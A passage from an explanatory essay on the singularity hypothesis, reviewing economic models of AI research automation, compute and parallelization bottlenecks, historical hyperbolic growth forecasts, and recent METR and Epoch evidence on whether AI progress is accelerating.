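Researchers can estimate λ/β without measuring λ and β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the benefit of additional research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For chips, transistor counts doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so the ratio is about 5.

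Eth and Davidson applied this method to AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected evidence on software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and estimated research effort from the number of human researchers in the field. They found that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, progress would keep accelerating once AI could do all AI research, even with a fixed stock of chips, and far better systems might follow within months.

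This result is uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the same ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The authors also warn that available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

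The answer can depend on what counts as research effort. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, a common estimate for language models. If effort means staff, and staff numbers double every year, λ/β is about 1.6, which implies an explosion after full automation. If effort means computing power, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio is about 0.9, which implies that progress fizzles out. Cunningham and colleagues combine staff and computing power, estimate that the total also triples every year, and get a ratio of exactly 1.

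### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Millions of AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for the same computers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the table, research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, and only labour increases.

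| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times as much | Just under 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and research effort soon reaches a ceiling. Adding AI researchers then cannot sustain an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this condition fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and an explosion requires only that λ be larger than β.

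Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more strongly companies responded by using more computing power per researcher, the more easily one can replace the other, and the higher σ is. This model gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

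Their second model counts experiments instead of computing power. As the newest AI systems get larger, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so each experiment can become more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

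One model therefore allows for an explosion and the other nearly rules it out, but the data are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power companies used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong for that reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

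Eth and Davidson reply to the worry about computing power that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips should be able to run more and more of them. This reply fails in Whitfill and Wu's second model, which counts only experiments close to the size of the newest system. Better algorithms make the newest system more powerful to the same degree, so the number of such experiments stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Testing ideas at a fixed fraction of full size, such as a thousandth, would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

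### How many researchers can work at once?

A second bottleneck concerns λ, which the equation treats as a constant. This means that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there were a hundred or a billion to begin with. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the project, they cannot finish in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements one after another.

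Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. An accurate simulation of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard prediction of an explosion is unaffected.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later.
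- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and growth does not keep accelerating.

AI systems that do research can share code and experimental records more directly than human teams can, and a new copy doesn't need years of training. Trammell expects a large one-off gain when these systems replace human teams. But copies would still share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He adds that future AI teams could be more varied than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

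If Trammell is right, a historical λ/β above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed computing power. To gather the missing evidence, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents start to duplicate one another's work.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

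Besides improving software, AI could help design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in each sector helps the others, in an economy that invests part of its output in research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

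In the most dramatic of the recent results, the same economists write in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks would be enough for fully explosive growth. They explain that this low threshold assumes σ is 1 between tasks, meaning rapid progress in the automated tasks can always make up for slow progress in the rest.

The economists Jones and Tonetti assume instead that tasks are strong complements, with σ well below 1. They fit their model to the history of automation and find that growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly. Even after machines take over most tasks, the tasks still done by people limit total output. Davidson and colleagues respond that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The two groups disagree mainly about how soon AI could take over the last and hardest tasks,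 and neither has direct evidence about this.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* (2025) gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the improvement of chip technology 65%, and the production of more chips 80%. These probabilities are rough judgements. Their order makes sense given the historical ratio of about 5 for chips, but the two chip loops are also likely to be slower, since they require companies to design chips, build factories and earn money.

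### Is the loop strong enough now?

Most of these models ask what would happen after AI had taken over all or most research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. When AI does all the research, a 1% rise in software efficiency increases research labour by 1%. While people still do much of the work, the increase is smaller. If it is s%, growth accelerates when:

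s × λ/β > 1

They take λ/β to be 1, so s must be more than 1. To estimate s, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. A 1% rise in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For that rise to increase research effort by 1%, a one-point gain must increase it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

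The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues consider this figure very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these numbers, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain acceleration.

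The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs, most of all to how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. In the next table, only that growth rate varies, and research effort is still assumed to triple every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
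| 3-fold | Initial training of language models | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

All four growth rates come from published estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues. With the last rate, a gain of 9% per point is more than enough to make the loop self-sustaining already. A lower estimate of the productivity gain weakens the case for a self-sustaining loop. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is only 2% to 4% per point over 16 points.

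A second method also makes the loop look weaker. Older research on the trade-off between training a better system and running more copies of an existing one implies that an extra index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. The extra copies increase research effort in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. No company has published that share, but if it is 10%, an extra point increases research effort by 1.5% to 3%, so the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach the 15% threshold. The share would have to be at least 50% to reach it.

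Naam (2026), a technologist and science-fiction writer who expects very rapid progress in AI, reaches the same range in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. His estimate uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, so it is not independent support for their conclusion.

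The other estimates also overlap. Halperin, Trammell, Whitfill and Wu all helped write Cunningham's paper, and many of the calculations rely on the same few estimates of algorithmic progress. A single mistake in the efficiency figures could affect almost all of these results, whereas the lines of evidence for common descent are separate.

All these figures are also averages over the past, and the loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop could therefore be too weak to set off an explosion under today's partial automation but strong enough under full automation, as Eth and Davidson predict.

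### An explosion or a growth spurt?

Even a feedback loop that becomes strong enough to accelerate growth may later weaken. AI is likely to speed up some kinds of research more than others, especially those where it can easily check results. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs on a chip. If the code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed, however fast it finds improvements. Growth would accelerate for a while and then slow until AI could speed up the remaining kinds of research.

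Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they become useful. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large AI systems than for small ones. If that pattern is unavoidable, a burst of software research on a fixed stock of chips would produce ideas that nobody could use until companies built more hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for and find algorithms that don't need more of them.

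Acceleration could also be confined to certain fields. AI systems could keep getting better at programming, mathematics and optimizing other AI systems, where computers can check the answers, without improving as quickly in fields where checking is slow or data are scarce. This would satisfy the equation for software efficiency, but it might not bring the radical break in human history that the singularity hypothesis predicts. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in the other fields too.

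## Whether population and economic history show accelerating growth

The feedback loop in which AI improves AI has only just begun, but a similar loop may have run for thousands of years. More people produce more ideas, and better ideas allow the world to feed more people. If this loop made growth accelerate in the past, the singularity hypothesis deserves a higher starting probability than it would otherwise.

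### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with a date in its title. World population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, they wrote, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

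N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99 relates the number of people, N, to the year, t. For 1960, when 66.87 years were left until 2026.87, it gives a population of 2.79 billion. For 2020, when 6.87 years were left, it gives 26.6 billion.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
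| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Population stayed slightly ahead of the formula for more than 30 years. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994. Population fell behind soon afterwards and never caught up.

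Population growth stopped accelerating well over a decade before the total fell visibly behind the forecast. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the economist David Roodman (2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, when the formula required 2.4%.

Population growth slowed because people became richer and had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. The three authors had expected technology to keep everyone fed, and joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. Kremer lists several likely reasons why richer people have fewer children, including longer education and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up to spend time on children. Human biology would have kept population from following the formula anyway. By 2020, the formula implied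 a doubling time of three and a half years, while AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility.

The forecast had a margin of error of 5.5 years, but moving the date to 2032 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives about 15 billion people in 2020, which is far too many. A similar forecast for world output has also failed. According to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, the same kind of curve fitted to world output from the year 1 to 1973 reaches infinity on 23 July 2005.

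Like Kurzweil's curves, these hyperbolas fitted the past closely without showing that the causes of growth would last. Growth may still have accelerated before 1960, even though the forecasts failed. They failed because parents decided to have fewer children as they grew richer. That reason may not apply to every hyperbolic forecast, since companies that grow richer may well decide to build more computers.

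### More people, more ideas

Kremer turned the loop into an economic model. He starts from the fact that many people can use an idea at once, so an invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history population rose until it reached the limit that technology could support. Population therefore grew in step with technology:

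growth rate of population = constant × population

In the growth equation used for AI, this corresponds to an exponent r of 2. Kremer compared the formula with estimates for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in yearly growth. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

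A second test compares isolated regions, so it does not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced faster. Europeans re-established contact after 1492, and the table describes the regions around 1500. For the predictions, Kremer gave every region the same starting population density and chose the constant that fits the Old World.

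| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Fitted |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

According to Kremer, the regions' technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmanians had neither of those tools. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

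If land area had nothing to do with technology, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. This is useful evidence, but chance is again a weak alternative explanation. Larger landmasses also have more plants and animals that people can domesticate, which could produce the same order even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer also knew the result before he devised the test, and his model underestimates the population density of the Americas by a factor of more than six. The comparison supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but it does not show how strongly growth accelerates.

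Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. As technology improves faster, population growth can no longer keep up, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Extra output then stops producing extra inventors. For growth to accelerate this way again, something other than people would have to do research and multiply as the economy grows. AI could do that, which is why many economists who study the history of growth are interested in it.

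### Separate phases or one accelerating curve?

Because population growth has slowed, later researchers have preferred to study the total output of the world economy. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used a series that DeLong (1998) had built from population figures and estimates of income, and extended it to two million years. In a version revised in 2000, he argued that history consists of a few long phases of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before:

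| Phase | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, but output has never grown that fast. In Hanson's model, the move to industry is a slow transition that was still under way when he wrote, with output doubling about every 15 years.

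Hanson's sum of four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his curve would be expected to fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three.

Hanson's reading does not make a future acceleration unlikely. If the next phase speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, output will double every one or two weeks. The abstract of another version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time of days. This precision is illusory, because the estimate rests on three past jumps, the first of which compares growth in the hunting phase with the growth of animal brains. The estimated date of the next phase is no more reliable. If the industrial phase had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996.

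In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman returns to a single accelerating process, in which output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but adds random shocks that push output up or down at every moment. He fits the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimates a growth exponent of 1.55, which means that each doubling of the world economy takes about a third less time than the last.

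The shocks strongly affect the predicted date of infinite output. Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, with different random shocks each time, and the median date was 1527. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never explode was about one in 10^69. Like Theobald's factor in favour of common ancestry, this figure assumes that the model is correct.

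Roodman's own checks suggest that his model underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only and looked at where the next output figure fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the real figures should have been spread evenly from low to high. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low.

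The gap has since widened. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 6.5% a year in 2019 and about 8% in 2025, but the world economy grew by only about 3% in 2025. A few years of slow growth are weak evidence against a process that has run for millennia, especially when they include a pandemic. But under Roodman's model there is a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043, so growth rates will soon provide a much stronger test of the model.

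Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and might either surge or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the explosive growth in his simulation turned into a collapse.

He also argues on theoretical grounds that steady growth is no more natural than accelerating growth. Standard economic models produce steady growth because their designers assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. Suppose instead that people invest part of their output in technology. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The economy can then invest four times as much, so growth speeds up. The argument is sound within those models, but it depends on research continuing to improve technology.

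### Garfinkel's objection to the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the data from before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of separate phases. He traced Kremer's population estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to what he calls a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

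Other data sets provide little independent support. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Angus Maddison, an economist whose figures many researchers use, relied heavily on one of Kremer's main sources for the centuries before 1500. Early estimates of world output are little more than population estimates. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income.

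Kremer's main source puts world population in the year 1 at 170 million, but his appendix also lists an estimate by the demographer John Durand with a midpoint of 300 million. The table shows how the choice of estimate affects calculated growth, assuming 4 million people in 10,000 BC and using each source's figure for 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
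|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.035% |

Growth sped up after the year 1 under the first estimate but slowed down under the second, so whether the data show acceleration depends on one disputed ancient figure.

Garfinkel considers a single jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. He also examined archaeological data that economists had not used before and found weak evidence against such a trend. When he ran an analysis like Kremer's from 10,000 BC onwards, he could not clearly distinguish the growth from ordinary exponential growth until he included data from about 1750.

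The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use, but replied that discarding them only removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and does not favour separate phases. Growth kept rising for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with three separate exponentials fits that period very badly.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate is proportional to size. Rejecting an exponent of 2 does not rule out Roodman's 1.55, which also leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this criticism, and Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in separate episodes, all of which may already be over.

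Population growth accelerated between prehistory and the twentieth century, even if the data contain very large errors. If population had grown by just 0.1% a year after 10,000 BC, 4 million people would have become almost 90 billion by the year 1, so average growth in ancient times must have been far slower than the 2% of the 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated gradually or in jumps, which affects what we should expect next. A gradual process should produce steadily rising growth rates before an explosion, but a jump could follow decades of nearly constant growth rates.

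### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in recent statistics. He starts with an economy that combines a fixed number of workers with "information capital", such as computers and software, which becomes 10% more productive every year. If machines can easily replace workers, information capital gradually takes over most production, including the production of more information capital. In his simulation, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years if the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, but slows if it is below 1.

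Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. This route to a singularity therefore differs from one in which AI speeds up research. Nordhaus worked out which changes should appear in economic data as a singularity approaches, and compared them with US figures up to about 2015. The table draws on several versions of his paper.

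| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 | None |
| Wage growth rises | Failed: it was slowing | None |
| Capital goods become cheaper at an accelerating rate | Failed | None |
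| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | Failed: it was falling slowly relative to output | None |
| Capital takes a growing share of national income | Passed: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100 |
| Information capital becomes a growing share of all capital | Passed, from a low level | More than a century away |

Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when about 80% of income goes to the owners of capital. He got the date of 2100 by extending the recent trend in capital's share of income to that level. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reported from an early draft that information assets made up only 6% or 7% of the capital stock.

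Nordhaus also checked whether official statistics were missing a productivity boom. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should appear to grow more productive for no visible reason. He found no broad sign of this. He also addressed Quiggin's question of whether people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. He found that the sectors with the fastest price falls were taking a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed overall growth a little.

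More recent figures are somewhat more favourable to the hypothesis:

- **Productivity.** US output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019. That is a real improvement, but growth was just as fast during the computer boom around 2000.
- **Capital's share of income.** In the third quarter of 2025, about 46% of US business income went to capital, the highest share since records began in 1947. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, it would still take until the late 2090s to reach 80%.
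- **Investment.** Spending on information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that it accounted for 92% of economic growth in those months. This shows how much companies expect from AI, but building data centres adds to output whether or not the data centres later make anyone more productive.

The productivity test is the most informative because the hypothesis predicts rising growth. The two tests that Nordhaus's data passed are much less informative. Software would become a larger part of the economy under ordinary exponential growth too, and capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers. The distant dates are also weak evidence against a singularity, because Nordhaus found them by assuming that present trends continue at the same pace, and supporters of the hypothesis reject that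 assumption.

An economic explosion would also show up late in national statistics. If a fully automated sector made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. It would take almost seven years to reach a tenth of the economy, and would then add about ten points the following year. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that an explosion had not begun by 2015, but they provide little evidence about growth in the 2030s.

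### Counting by years or by doublings

Past accelerations can help set a starting probability for the next one, but the result depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of output. Hanson's history contains two large accelerations, to farming and to industry, in about two million years, which implies a chance of about 0.01% in any given century. However, world output doubled only about 16 times during the hunting and farming phases, so there was one acceleration for every eight doublings. At 3% growth, the economy doubles more than four times in a century. If each doubling brings the same chance of a new acceleration, the probability for the next century is about 40%.

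Counting by doublings makes sense if a larger economy produces more new ideas. Kremer's evidence from isolated regions gives some support for this, but two accelerations are too few to show that the chance per doubling is constant. History therefore undermines both the confident forecast of an explosion around 2047 and the assumption that growth will stay near 3% because it has done so for decades. It gives reason to use a starting probability well above the 0.1% used earlier to illustrate Thorstad's "extraordinary" claim, at least for some large increase in economic growth. Such an increase could still stop far short of a singularity, as the last one did.

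## Whether AI progress is speeding up because AI does the research

Historians have to reconstruct the loop between population and ideas from poor records, but researchers can watch the loop between AI and AI research while it runs. Discussions of what they have found often merge three separate claims:

- AI is improving fast.
- The rate of improvement is rising.
- The rate is rising because AI systems do part of the research.

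AI can progress quickly without its growth rate rising, as with any steady exponential trend. The growth rate can also rise for reasons other than AI doing the research, for example if investors suddenly pay for many more chips. Only a speed-up caused by AI doing the research bears directly on an intelligence explosion, which also requires the speed-up to keep growing.

### Two measures of AI progress

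METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR estimates the agent would succeed 50% of the time. To measure task length, METR hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer.

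The time horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks with a method called item response theory, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide. The method estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. In its usual form, the equation is:

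expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1 and a model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, the hard benchmark is 2.2 units more difficult. A later model that scores 90% on the hard benchmark is 2.2 units more able than the first, even if it was never tested on the easy one. The index can therefore track progress for years, even as models outgrow one benchmark after another.

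Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points, so a steady rise of 14 points a year equals the gain from about three such doublings a year. That is very fast exponential growth, but if progress were accelerating, the score would rise by more points each year.

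### Is the pace rising?

For years, the growth rate of the time horizon did not increase either. METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. In a January 2026 update, METR estimated the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days.

Estimates of the doubling time are shorter for recent periods. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that it is now about 3.6 months.

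| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. The best ones now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR changed its tasks between these measurements, so part of the difference may come from the tests.

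Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans do not seem to explain the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting failed attempts changed the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may also have introduced bias by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

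A longer time horizon also need not mean proportionally greater ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This does not explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025 and have since been improving over the harder range.

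The capability index has only recently risen above its trend. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, and a five-point gain would have taken slightly more than four months at the old pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. Two high scores in one month could mark the start of faster progress or a one-time jump.

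Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Developers have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. AI progress is probably speeding up for work of that kind, but the evidence for other work is much weaker.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

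Public test scores can show that AI progress has sped up, but not why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between 12 August and 29 October, with the combined hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

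METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
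| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

To explain the 1.4 for all developers, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, that share would mean AI alone brought it to about 1.7. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life"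 suggesting that it soon might.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors speed up. Anyone can repeat Penny's comparison of five proteins, but here readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it.

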